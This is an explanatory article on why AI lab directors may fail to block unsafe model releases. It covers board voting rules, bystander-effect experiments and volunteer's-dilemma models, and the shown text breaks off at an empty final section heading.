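# Diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance among directors of AI labs

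## Which directors can block a decision at an AI lab

Diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance are two ideas from social psychology about why people in groups fail to act. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. Pluralistic ignorance means that most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Both matter for the boards of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because a board is a small group with formal power over risky decisions and can hold that power without any member ever using it.

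In a hypothetical case, an AI lab's managers want to release a new model. All five of the lab's directors privately doubt that it is safe enough, and any one of them could stop the release. None of them objects, so the lab releases the model.

Whether one director can block a decision depends on the board's decision rule, meaning how many directors must agree before the board approves or stops something. At the labs whose structures are best known, one director usually can't stop a release alone. The five directors may have stayed silent because each felt that objecting was the others' job as much as her own, or because each took the others' silence for confidence, but both explanations assume that any one of them could have stopped the release.

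### What a board does and who sits on it

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors manage a corporation's business or direct those who do. This applies to Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' interests against a wider good. The section also covers nonprofit corporations, such as the OpenAI Foundation that oversees OpenAI, unless their charters provide otherwise. In practice, directors supervise the chief executive, approve major decisions and leave the rest to managers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, a business-school commentary, directors delegate "most, if not all" execution.

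A model release may never come to a vote, because section 141 doesn't require managers to ask the board before they ship a product. People below those managers usually make the choices that precede a release, such as how to test a model and whether to stop a test that looks odd. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's oversight, attributes the decisions that led up to the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face to OpenAI's employees. It finds no public evidence on whether the directors responsible for safety knew of the earlier warning signs.

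Directors also differ in how they got their seats. A founder director helped start the company and often runs it. Daniela Amodei, for example, co-founded Anthropic and is its president and board chair, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An independent director is not an executive and has no other ties to the company that its rules treat as compromising. OpenAI's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director, and Not For Private Gain points out that the chief executives of Nubank and BNY Mellon, who joined the board in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

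An investor director holds a board seat that investors fill. Venture investors usually obtain the right to designate at least one, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, although OpenAI's 2023 board had no investor seat. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American venture industry's trade body, publishes a model charter called the *Certificate of Incorporation*. Its notes state that an investor director owes her duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, so she is not the investor's delegate.

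The three kinds of director probably know different things. A founder who runs the lab can see test results as they arrive, while an outsider mostly reads what managers send her. The Delaware Code allows for this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Some directors are also easier to remove than others. Shareholders who can elect a director can generally remove her, so a director who blocks an important decision may lose her seat.

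### Four decision rules

Under the Delaware Code, a board decides by a majority vote of the directors present, unless the company's charter or bylaws require more. More than half of the directors must attend to make a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. On a five-member board, approval takes three votes if everyone attends and two if only three directors do. A company may lower its quorum to a third of the board. The law firm DLA Piper gives the example of a seven-member board where three directors attend and two votes carry the motion. A worried director who skips the meeting may therefore make approval easier. Founders can also be outvoted. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, when one of the three founders on the six-member board turned against the other two.

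Section 141(f) lets a board take any action without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically. On DLA Piper's seven-member board, a motion that could pass with two votes in a meeting would need seven signatures. Boards often give their final approval this way because directors are hard to assemble at short notice, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Streamlining Board Approvals*. OpenAI's nonprofit board used a unanimous written consent to define the authority of its own safety committee, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish that document.

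A director can stop a written consent by refusing to sign it. This is a single veto, meaning she can use it without anyone else's agreement, but it blocks only the procedure. Her colleagues can then call a meeting and approve the same decision by majority. Her refusal gains her a delay and a discussion, which may be quite useful for five people who have never compared their doubts.

The third rule requires the consent of a particular investor or of the director whom investors chose. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, a class of shares with special rights, and the investor Brad Feld (2005) described the "protective provisions" attached to it as "effectively veto rights". The typical clause he gives requires the consent of holders of a majority of the preferred shares, so the veto belongs to the class. But Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* warns that a lead investor with less than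 half of the preferred stock may ask for a threshold that must include its own vote, which would give that investor a veto of its own.

Those powers belong to shareholders. NVCA's model charter can give directors a similar power through an optional definition of "Requisite Directors", which requires approval by the board, including the preferred directors (those whom the preferred stockholders elect) or a majority of them. If there is only one preferred director, she can veto any matter for which the charter requires this approval. If there are three and the charter requires only a majority of them, she needs one of the other two to join her to block a decision.

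Delaware's courts have made it harder to give particular directors a veto by private contract. Troutman's *Modeling the Market* summarises a 2015 ruling that a requirement for a specific director's approval is valid only in the charter, not in the bylaws or a side agreement. In February 2024, in the *Moelis* case, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down terms that obliged a company to get a key stockholder's prior approval, because they impeded the board's independent judgment. Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* recounts that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) revised its model documents within weeks. Its model investors' rights agreement once listed acts that needed the consent of directors designated by investors. The covenants in NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025) include no such list, and most of them lapse when the company first sells shares to the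 public. Anthropic has filed to go public, and OpenAI is reportedly planning to.

Chambers lists the matters that usually require these consents: mergers and asset sales, winding up the company, issuing shares that rank equal to or above the investors' own, harmful changes to the charter, and dividends. The list does not include product releases, so on these terms an investor director who thinks a model is dangerous cannot block its release. She might threaten to withhold consent to the next share issue, but that would be a clumsy way to stop a release, and carrying out the threat would call into question whether she was meeting her duties to the other stockholders.

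Finally, a board can give a committee the power to halt. The Delaware Code lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, which by default also acts by majority of the members present. The clearest example at an AI lab is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt model releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. A committee lowers the number of allies an objector needs, from two on a full board of five to one on a committee of three, but only a committee of one would give a single director a veto.

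Single vetoes are uncommon on AI lab boards. Public accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic describe no director who can stop a model release alone. An independent trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, but a majority of the seven directs those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so no founder can block a decision alone. Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares without general voting rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The single vetoes that can be found come from procedural rules on written consent or from protective provisions for investors.

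A lab could still give individual directors a real veto. Its bylaws could require a unanimous board vote for releases, or its charter could give one director extra votes. Bylaws and investor contracts are often private, so outsiders cannot rule out that some lab has done this.

### What one objector can do

Suppose the release needs the board's approval, all five directors attend, and four vote yes. If approval must be unanimous, the fifth director is pivotal, meaning her choice changes the outcome given what the others do. If a majority is enough, the model is released even if she votes no.

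Suppose each of the other four directors votes no with probability *p*, independently of one another. Under majority rule, the fifth director's vote decides the outcome only if the four split evenly, which happens with probability 6*p*²(1−*p*)². Under unanimity, her vote decides the outcome only if none of the four objects, which happens with probability (1−*p*)⁴. At *p* = 0.1, these probabilities are about 5% and 66%. At *p* = 0.5, they are about 38% and 6%, and her vote matters less often under unanimity because another director will probably veto the decision. Real directors watch and influence each other, so their votes aren't independent and these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for an actual board. They do show that a director's reasons for speaking up depend on the voting rule and on what she expects of her colleagues.

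The effect of directors' silence also depends on whether the release needs the board's approval. If it does, silence cannot carry it, because under the default rule a majority of the directors present must vote yes, and an abstention has the same effect as a no. Written consent is stricter and requires every director to sign. If the release is approved, at least some of the "silent" directors have therefore voted or signed for it despite their doubts. If managers may go ahead unless the board or a committee halts them, silence is enough for the release to proceed, and a director who wants to stop it must find a majority for stopping it. On the board of five, that means winning over two other directors.

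In the example, all five directors have doubts, so the first one to speak has four potential allies without knowing it. She has no veto, but a few sentences from her at the right meeting might have the same effect. The puzzle therefore remains under majority rule, though in a weaker form, because any of the five could start an effort to stop the release, but its success depends on what the others then do.

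The voting rule also affects blame, which is the judgment that a director did wrong and must answer for it. A director who could have vetoed a decision alone but kept quiet cannot claim that her objection would have changed nothing. Under majority rule she can try to claim this, but she has to explain why she never looked for two allies. Blame also depends on other facts. An excuse removes it even though the decision was wrong, as when managers faked the test results and the director had no way to tell. Mitigating facts lessen it, so a director who had one evening to read a long safety report may deserve less blame than one who had a month. Aggravating facts, such as an earlier warning that she ignored, increase it. These moral judgments can differ from legal ones. The Delaware Code's protection for good-faith reliance on officers may spare a director from liability but leave open whether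 she should have asked more questions.

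## Diffusion of responsibility in experiments and in the boardroom

On the hypothetical board of five worried directors, each may have kept quiet because any of the other four could have objected instead. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s, mostly among strangers at staged emergencies. They have found that a person is often less likely to help when others are present, which they call the bystander effect. Diffusion of responsibility is one explanation for it.

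### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the New York Times wrongly reported that 38 witnesses had watched without calling the police. Police records showed that some people did try to call for help, according to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a psychology textbook, and in 2016 the newspaper admitted that it had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". The story had already prompted an experiment whose results don't depend on its accuracy.

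Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students at New York University into separate small rooms and told them they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The separate rooms were supposedly meant to spare everyone embarrassment, and the experimenter promised not to listen. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a participant could hear the current speaker but couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. In fact there were no other listeners, and every voice except the participant's came from a tape.

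The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet, about two minutes after he had started. Some participants believed that only they had heard this, some that one other student had, and some that four others had. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report it.

Of the participants who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed there was one other listener and 31% among those who believed there were four. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. The groups were small (31% is four people out of 13), so the percentages are only rough estimates. Participants who believed there were four other listeners were reliably slower to respond than those who believed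 there was one or none, but the difference between one and none could have been due to chance.

The participants who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. It seemed to Darley and Latané that these people were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended. Scores on personality scales did not predict who helped. Participants who believed others were listening said this had not affected them, although their response times suggest it had. A director could be similarly mistaken about why she kept quiet.

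### Felt duty and fear of being judged

Popular accounts of the bystander effect often conflate diffusion of responsibility with two other processes. An onlooker may fear looking foolish if she raises a false alarm, or she may see that everyone else is calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. The intercom ruled out this last process, which Latané and Darley studied separately by letting smoke into a room where people could watch each other.

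If only one person hears a call for help, she feels all the pressure to respond, but if five people hear it, each feels only part of that pressure. Darley and Latané added that each of the five may also expect a smaller share of the blame, and may assume that someone out of sight is already dealing with the problem.

Participants also feared being judged. They worried about overreacting, ruining the experiment and breaking the anonymity that the experimenter had stressed. But participants who believed they were the only listener had the same worries and usually went for help anyway. Darley and Latané argued that the presence of others reduced the pressure to act, so these worries were more often enough to stop people from getting help.

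*Empowering bystanders*, a 2026 paper on bullying at universities, sets out a five-step model in which a bystander has to notice an event, see it as a problem, accept responsibility, choose a response and carry it out. Diffusion of responsibility stops people at the third step, and fear stops them at the last. A director who thinks safety is mainly her colleagues' business may never work out what she would say against a release. If she is instead afraid of looking ignorant, she may bring a written objection to the meeting and not read it out. Reminding directors that each of them is responsible would help more with the first problem than with the second.

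### How large the effect is and when it shrinks

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, but its average size is modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants, and found an average effect of *g* = −0.35. This means that people in company helped less than people alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of this size would lower the share to about 35%, a much smaller fall than in the seizure experiment.

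The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the risk to the helper was physical. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising dangerous emergencies sooner and finding them more alarming. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, against 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with another person went to help.

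The meta-analysis also found a weaker effect when people knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors playing passive onlookers. Some of the best-known laboratory results may therefore overstate the effect in ordinary groups, whose members are free to act.

In some recent studies, people said what they would do in an imagined situation, and the results are more mixed. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study from 2024, compared 806 people who imagined being the only witness with 752 who imagined being one of several. The first group rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.45 on average and the second at 5.14, but their willingness to help the victim hardly differed (6.42 and 6.31). In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, from 2026, people were less inclined to call the police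 or help the victim if there were other witnesses, but the presence of others made little difference to how inclined they were to confront the harasser or ask others for help.

It is easy to imagine yourself acting bravely, so these studies are weak evidence about behaviour. The result on asking for help is still relevant to boards, because a director who wouldn't object in a meeting might telephone a colleague beforehand, and under majority rule that call may be more useful than objecting.

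### Why more bystanders can still mean more help

A victim can be more likely to get help when more people are present, even if each person is less likely to give it. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, which may have inflated the figure, but the footage was silent, so they couldn't count anything people said.

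On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each conflict and fewer than four stepped in, but most victims still got help. Philpot and colleagues did not compare people in groups with people alone, so their results do not contradict the bystander effect.

If each of *n* people acts with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Darley and Latané used this formula to calculate the victim's chance of getting help. Their figures for the end of the seizure give a chance of 85% with one listener, about 86% with two and about 84% with five, so the extra people almost exactly made up for each person's reluctance. But help came later in the larger groups. Within 45 seconds, the chance of help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

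The same calculation gives a much worse result for a board that needs a majority. Suppose stopping a release takes three of five directors. The highest and lowest figures from the seizure experiment can stand in for the chance that each director acts.

| Chance that each director acts | At least one of five acts | At least three of five act |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 31% | 84% | 18% |

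If one director can veto the release, there is still a good chance that somebody will, even at the lower figure. If three must act, the chance of stopping the release falls from 97% to 18%. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore do far more damage on majority-rule boards, which AI labs usually have.

These numbers are only illustrations, because directors may not behave like students on an intercom, and on a real board one objection may prompt others. Something similar seems to happen on the street, where bystanders calm a fight more successfully when there are more of them and when they coordinate, according to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review.

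### Experiments closer to a board

Unlike a seizure or a street fight, a board's decisions are seldom both sudden and visible. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) studied a situation more like a director's, in which a few people have information that others lack. One player in their game offers to divide a pot of money among the rest, who can reject the offer. Only the proposer and one or two "insiders" know how large the pot is, and an insider can pay a small cost to reveal it.

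An insider benefits from revealing the size of a small pot, because the uninformed players might otherwise reject an offer that looks mean but isn't. When the pot is large, she gains nothing by revealing its size and would do so only out of concern for the other players. Close to 60% of insiders revealed the size of the pot when nobody else could. With a second insider in the game, the share fell to 20% for large pots but did not fall for small ones.

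Here, adding a second insider did not make up for each one's greater reluctance to speak. If two insiders each speak 20% of the time, independently, at least one speaks in 36% of cases, compared with 60% for an insider on her own. Adding people raises the chance that someone speaks only if each person's willingness doesn't fall too far.

A director who thinks a model could harm the public is probably more like the insider with the large pot. She knows things that outsiders do not, objecting may leave her worse off, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. The comparison is weaker if a disaster would also ruin her reputation or the value of her shares, because she would have selfish reasons to object. But shares can also give a director a selfish reason to want the model released.

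*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) examines how responsible people feel for shared decisions. Forty participants faced gambles under four conditions: they decided alone, decided with one other player whose choice might count instead of theirs, decided by majority vote in a group of five, or had another player decide for them. The participants did not know that wins and losses came equally often in every condition.

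Felt responsibility fell at each step, and 39 of the 40 participants showed the pattern clearly. Measured in standard deviations of each person's own ratings, it dropped by 0.76 from deciding alone to deciding in a pair, by another 0.24 from the pair to the group of five, and by 0.96 from the group to having no say. Most of the drop from sharing a decision therefore came with the first partner. Brain recordings also showed a weaker response to the result of the gamble when participants had less say in the choice.

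The researchers also expected people to use the group to avoid blame for bad results. Instead, participants lowered their ratings after a loss when they had decided alone, but not when a group had made the choice they had voted for. Being in a group did encourage them to claim credit for wins. This is some evidence against the view that people in groups mainly try to avoid blame, though the losses in the experiment were trivial.

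These ratings are also hard to apply to directors because El Zein and colleagues defined responsibility as the felt causal link between a person's decision and its result, not as a duty to act. One voter among five has less control than someone who decides alone, so a lower rating may be accurate. Feeling less responsible becomes dangerous when a director moves from "I have only one vote" to "it isn't my job to object".

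People also seem to seek out shared decisions after things go wrong. El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants, for *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*. In each round, participants chose whether to play a lottery alone or join a group and cast one of its five votes. About half almost always made the same choice, but overall, people playing alone were more likely to join the group after a bad result than after a good one.

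When participants voted in a group, their choices also depended less on the lotteries' expected value and on the regret that a bad choice might bring. Participants may have felt less responsible, but El Zein and Bahrami did not ask them whether they did, and mention that people may also have been saving effort. Either explanation would be a problem on a board. A director who expects to cast one of five votes may read the safety report less closely and so form fewer doubts about it, whether or not she would have voiced them.

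### From bystanders to directors

Directors differ from the students on the intercom in several ways that should weaken the effect, some more than others. Boards are small, and their members are named, know each other, are usually paid, and are legally required to oversee the company.

Having few directors probably does little to protect a board from diffusion of responsibility. In the seizure experiment, participants helped clearly less when they believed four others were listening, which is as many colleagues as a director has on a board of five. The presence of just one other insider cut altruistic whistleblowing by two thirds.

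Being named should help more, since a director cannot expect to stay anonymous if the decision goes badly. But a director who objects is also named, and if the model turns out to be harmless, her colleagues will remember that she wanted to delay it. The loss of anonymity may therefore strengthen the fear of being judged even as it weakens the diffusion of responsibility.

Knowing the other people present can also make a director more or less likely to act. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who were not strangers, and suggest that such people can count on each other for physical support. In a boardroom, that support would be a second vote. Directors can also talk to each other, which the students could not do, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract the diffusion of responsibility. But unlike a passer-by, who can walk away after misjudging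 a quarrel, a director has to work with the same people next month.

A director's formal duty to act is probably the strongest protection against diffusion of responsibility. She accepted her seat knowing what it involved, whereas nobody had appointed the students to look after the man on the intercom. But a board holds its main powers jointly, so a director can acknowledge that the board must oversee safety without feeling that she in particular must raise a doubt at a given meeting. The duty is clearest when it comes with a specific task, such as reading the test results and reporting on them at the next meeting.

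The bystander effect should be stronger for the hazards that an AI lab's board considers than for a seizure. The effect shrinks when people can see the threat, as with the large violent man, but a model may be dangerous without appearing so, and directors mostly see test scores, summaries and managers' opinions. Directors who object also take social and financial risks, and Fischer and colleagues found a stronger effect when the risks of intervening were not physical.

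Slow decisions could make diffusion of responsibility worse. In the seizure experiment, everyone who reported the seizure did so within three minutes, although participants had six. Directors have weeks, and a worried director can tell herself that there will be another test or meeting before the release. The extra time also lets her ask questions and find allies, so it does harm mainly when she has no deadline for deciding.

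The 2024 study *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they saw someone competent among the bystanders. Darley and Latané had found no such pattern when the other supposed listener was a medical trainee, but only five participants were in that group, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill. Judging a model's safety does take skill, so a director with a background in finance may reasonably leave the details to a colleague who understands machine learning. That colleague may not know that everyone is relying on her.

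Dividing tasks has a similar effect. If a committee handles safety, its members should feel more responsible and the other directors less. This is sensible when the committee does its work and the others check that it has. But because the committee exists, the other directors may assume, as Darley and Latané described, that somebody must already be doing something.

These comparisons suggest that the effect would be weakest for a director with a specific safety task and strongest for an outsider who has no such task and has vague doubts about a technical matter. The evidence is indirect, since none of the studies described here measured the effect on a real board. Their participants were students, people playing for small sums, survey respondents and strangers on the street.

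To measure diffusion of responsibility on a board, researchers would need to know what each director privately thought before a decision, who she believed could object, and what she then did. Minutes might show what she did, but rarely what she thought or who she believed could object. Comparing large boards with small ones would not be enough, because companies with large boards differ in many other ways. A more practical test would be to give directors a realistic release decision in an exercise, tell some that they alone can halt the release and others that any director can, and compare how often each group objects.

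## Why several people with a veto may all decline to use it

Directors may also stay silent after thinking the matter through. When each director holds a veto, one may decide that objecting is difficult and that a colleague will probably do it for her. She may also take her colleagues' approval as evidence that her own doubt is mistaken. She can reason in either way without being confused or feeling less responsible. Making it easier to object would help a director deterred by the difficulty, but not one who sincerely believes that her colleagues know better.

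### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose all five directors believe that a release would do harm, and any one of them can stop it. A director who vetoes it loses something, perhaps the chief executive's goodwill or her seat on the board. All five benefit if any one of them vetoes, so each wants a veto but would prefer somebody else to cast it. Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and linked it to diffusion of responsibility.

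Suppose *N* directors decide at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to veto a harmful action. Stopping the harm is worth *b* to each director, and any director who vetoes loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A director who vetoes therefore gets *b* − *c*. A director who abstains gets *b* if somebody else vetoes, and nothing otherwise.

Diekmann pointed out that neither vetoing nor staying silent is best in every case. A director who was certain that nobody else would veto would do it herself, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. If she were certain that a colleague would veto, she would stay silent. Five rational directors therefore can't all be certain that everyone will stay silent, because each of them would then veto. But if they are unsure what the others will do, they may all stay silent.

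To find out how often this happens, suppose every director abstains with the same probability *q*, and none could do better by changing her behaviour. Game theorists call this a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Abstaining leaves a director with *b* unless all *N* − 1 of her colleagues abstain too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). She is willing to go either way only if that equals what she gets by vetoing:

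b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

q^(N−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

All *N* directors abstain with probability q^N, which is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that the burden of using a veto is a fifth of the benefit of stopping the harm, so c/b = 0.2.

| Directors with a veto | Chance that each one vetoes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
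| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 9 | 18% | 16% |

A lone director always vetoes because nobody else can. Each added director is one more person who might veto, but also makes the others less likely to, and the second effect is slightly larger. The chance that nobody vetoes therefore rises as the board grows. It approaches but never exceeds 20%, which is the ratio of what a director loses by vetoing to what she gains if anyone vetoes.

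The probability *q* is easier to understand as each director's uncertainty about her colleagues, since real directors don't vote at random. She can't see who has little to lose by objecting or who has already decided to object.

On a board of five, the chance that nobody vetoes is 0.3% if *c* is a hundredth of *b*, 42% if it is half, and 76% if it is four fifths. A disaster caused by a dangerous AI model would be much worse than an awkward meeting, but *c*/*b* can still be substantial. This is because *b* is what stopping the release is worth to the director herself, and it shrinks when she is unsure that there is any danger. Suppose she would accept a loss of 100 times *c* to prevent a certain disaster, but puts the chance of disaster at 5%. Then *b* is only five times *c*, which is the ratio of 0.2 in the table. Directors who care little about harm to strangers, or have a lot to lose by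 objecting, would have a higher ratio.

The equilibrium is also bad for the directors. Each of them gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as she would get by always vetoing. If they agreed beforehand that one director would object, she would still get *b* − *c*, the other four would get *b*, and the harm would always be stopped. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, because the chosen director knows that nobody else will act. The directors would have to discuss who will object before they know whether anyone needs to, and they could take turns objecting.

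Another option is to collect objections privately and have one objector, chosen at random, veto in public. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, proved that when only one of the volunteers has to act, inaction still becomes more likely as the group grows. But this arrangement makes inaction less likely for a group of a given size. With c/b = 0.2, it lowers the chance that nobody comes forward from 4% to about 1% for two directors and from 13% to about 4% for five.

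### What people do in the laboratory

The formula makes the odd prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this with groups of two to 12 people who played 20 rounds. Each player received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, so the ratio of cost to benefit was 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

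Players in larger groups volunteered less, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. *Application*, a book chapter that re-analyses the data, estimates volunteering rates with a model that allows for mistakes. The table compares these estimates with the predictions of Diekmann's formula. The last column assumes that players chose independently.

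| Group size | Each volunteers (formula) | Each volunteers (estimate) | Nobody does (formula) | Nobody does (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The estimates come from a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes get it wrong, more often when the mistake loses them little. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain that such mistakes move everyone's chance of volunteering towards one half. In a group of two, where the formula predicts that people volunteer most of the time, mistakes make silence more common. In a group of 12, where volunteering should be rare, a few people volunteer by mistake, which is enough for the group to get a volunteer.

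Players also differed from one another more than this model predicts. Goeree and colleagues considered the possibility that some people enjoy volunteering and some dislike duplicating another person's effort. If directors vary as much, having one member who is quick to object could matter more than the number of directors on a board where a single veto is enough.

A director may face only one decision of this kind in her career, so an experiment without repetition is a useful check. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia make a single choice in groups of three, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts that close to half of the groups of 15 would have none even at the lower cost. At each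 cost, however, there were only six groups of 15 and one of each larger size. Individual volunteering also didn't fall steadily with group size, and roughly a fifth of people in groups of about 100 still volunteered.

The groups of three did much worse. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. The formula gives 35% and 72%. Its biggest errors are therefore in groups much larger than most boards, and it is fairly accurate for the smallest ones. For a group of six, the nearest in size to a board of five, the estimate from Goeree and colleagues' data is 11%, while the formula gives 19%, so the 13% in the first table may be somewhat too high. But the players were anonymous and couldn't talk, so a board that discusses a release properly should do better.

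### Directors with different costs

Some directors have more to lose by objecting than others. A director who is independently wealthy and doesn't care about staying on the board risks little by vetoing, while a founder may have to quarrel with close friends. It seems obvious that the director with the least to lose should veto, and this is an equilibrium, because the others have no reason to veto if they know she will, and she has good reason to if she knows they won't.

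But the mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result. In a two-director example, the personal harm from casting a veto is 10% of its benefit for the first director and 40% for the second. The first is indifferent between vetoing and staying silent only if the second stays silent 10% of the time, and the second is indifferent only if the first stays silent 40% of the time. So the director with more to lose vetoes 90% of the time and the other only 60%. This happens because each director's chance of vetoing has to keep her colleague indifferent, and a director with more to lose is indifferent only when her colleague is more likely to stay silent.

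People don't generally behave like this. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Healy and Pate, with groups of two or six, in which people volunteered less often as the cost increased. A board also can't count on an objection from the director with the least to lose by objecting. In *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* (1993), Diekmann examined unequal costs and conjectured that people would tend to settle on the equilibrium where the low-cost player acts if it was also the less risky one for players unsure of each other. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues re-examined this conjecture in theory and in an experiment in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, and found that it does not necessarily hold.

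The other directors on a board may all think the wealthy outsider is the natural person to object, without her knowing it. She may also misjudge how much her colleagues would risk by objecting, for example by assuming that a founder can speak freely because he is powerful.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the analysis so far, directors all decide at the same time. In practice, each can wait to see whether a colleague objects. In theory this should help, since a director who sees that nobody has objected can still use their veto.

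In an experiment that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that benefited all three. The round ended as soon as somebody did. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments. The other 16% ran out of time, even though every member could see that nobody had acted. In another study in the review, however, Otsubo and Rapoport found that members of groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts.

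*Volunteering a Public Service* studied a similar contest, a "war of attrition" in which each person can wait for someone else to take on a burdensome leading role. In theory, only one plan remains sensible at every stage, but the participants did not seem to find it obvious. Directors who wait for the "natural" objector to speak may therefore each have someone different in mind.

A veto is also harder to use late than early. By the week of a release, managers may have announced the date and customers may have planned around it, so a director who objects then will annoy more people than she would have a month before. If waiting raises the burden of casting a veto from a fifth of the veto's value to half, the chance under the formula that all five stay silent rises from 13% to 42%. A board could reduce this problem by setting the deadline for objections well before managers announce anything.

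### When stopping a release takes three directors

Now suppose the board decides by majority, so three of the five must object, and each objector bears the cost *c* whether or not they succeed. A director who expects nobody else to object has no reason to object herself, because she would bear that cost without changing the outcome. Everyone staying silent is then an equilibrium, which it can never be when each director has a veto.

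Other equilibria exist, and which one a board reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. A director's objection changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four object, so she is indifferent between objecting and staying silent when the chance of that equals c/b. If c/b = 0.2, this happens when each director objects either 76% of the time, in which case the board stops the harmful release 91% of the time, or 24% of the time, in which case it stops the release 9% of the time. The 24% rate is a tipping point. If directors expect each other to object less often than that, objecting isn't worthwhile, so they object even less. If they expect slightly more, objecting becomes worthwhile, and they move towards 76%.

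Both of these equilibria disappear if a director loses more by objecting than 37.5% of what a successful veto is worth to her, because when all directors object with the same probability, one director's objection decides the outcome at most 37.5% of the time. Three directors could still agree to object together, and each would have good reason to keep her word because the veto would fail without her. A private conversation before the meeting is therefore more useful on a majority-rule board than on one where any single director can veto.

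There is some evidence that people are more willing to help when they are needed. Murnighan and colleagues, also cited in Kopányi-Peuker's review, asked students about hypothetical situations and found that they were more willing to contribute when more volunteers were required. No money was at stake, so this only weakly supports the more hopeful equilibrium.

The original dilemma can also arise on a majority-rule board if one objection would be enough to get the other directors to object. The first director to speak is then the volunteer, and any of the other four could take on the burden of going first in her place.

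### Taking approval as evidence

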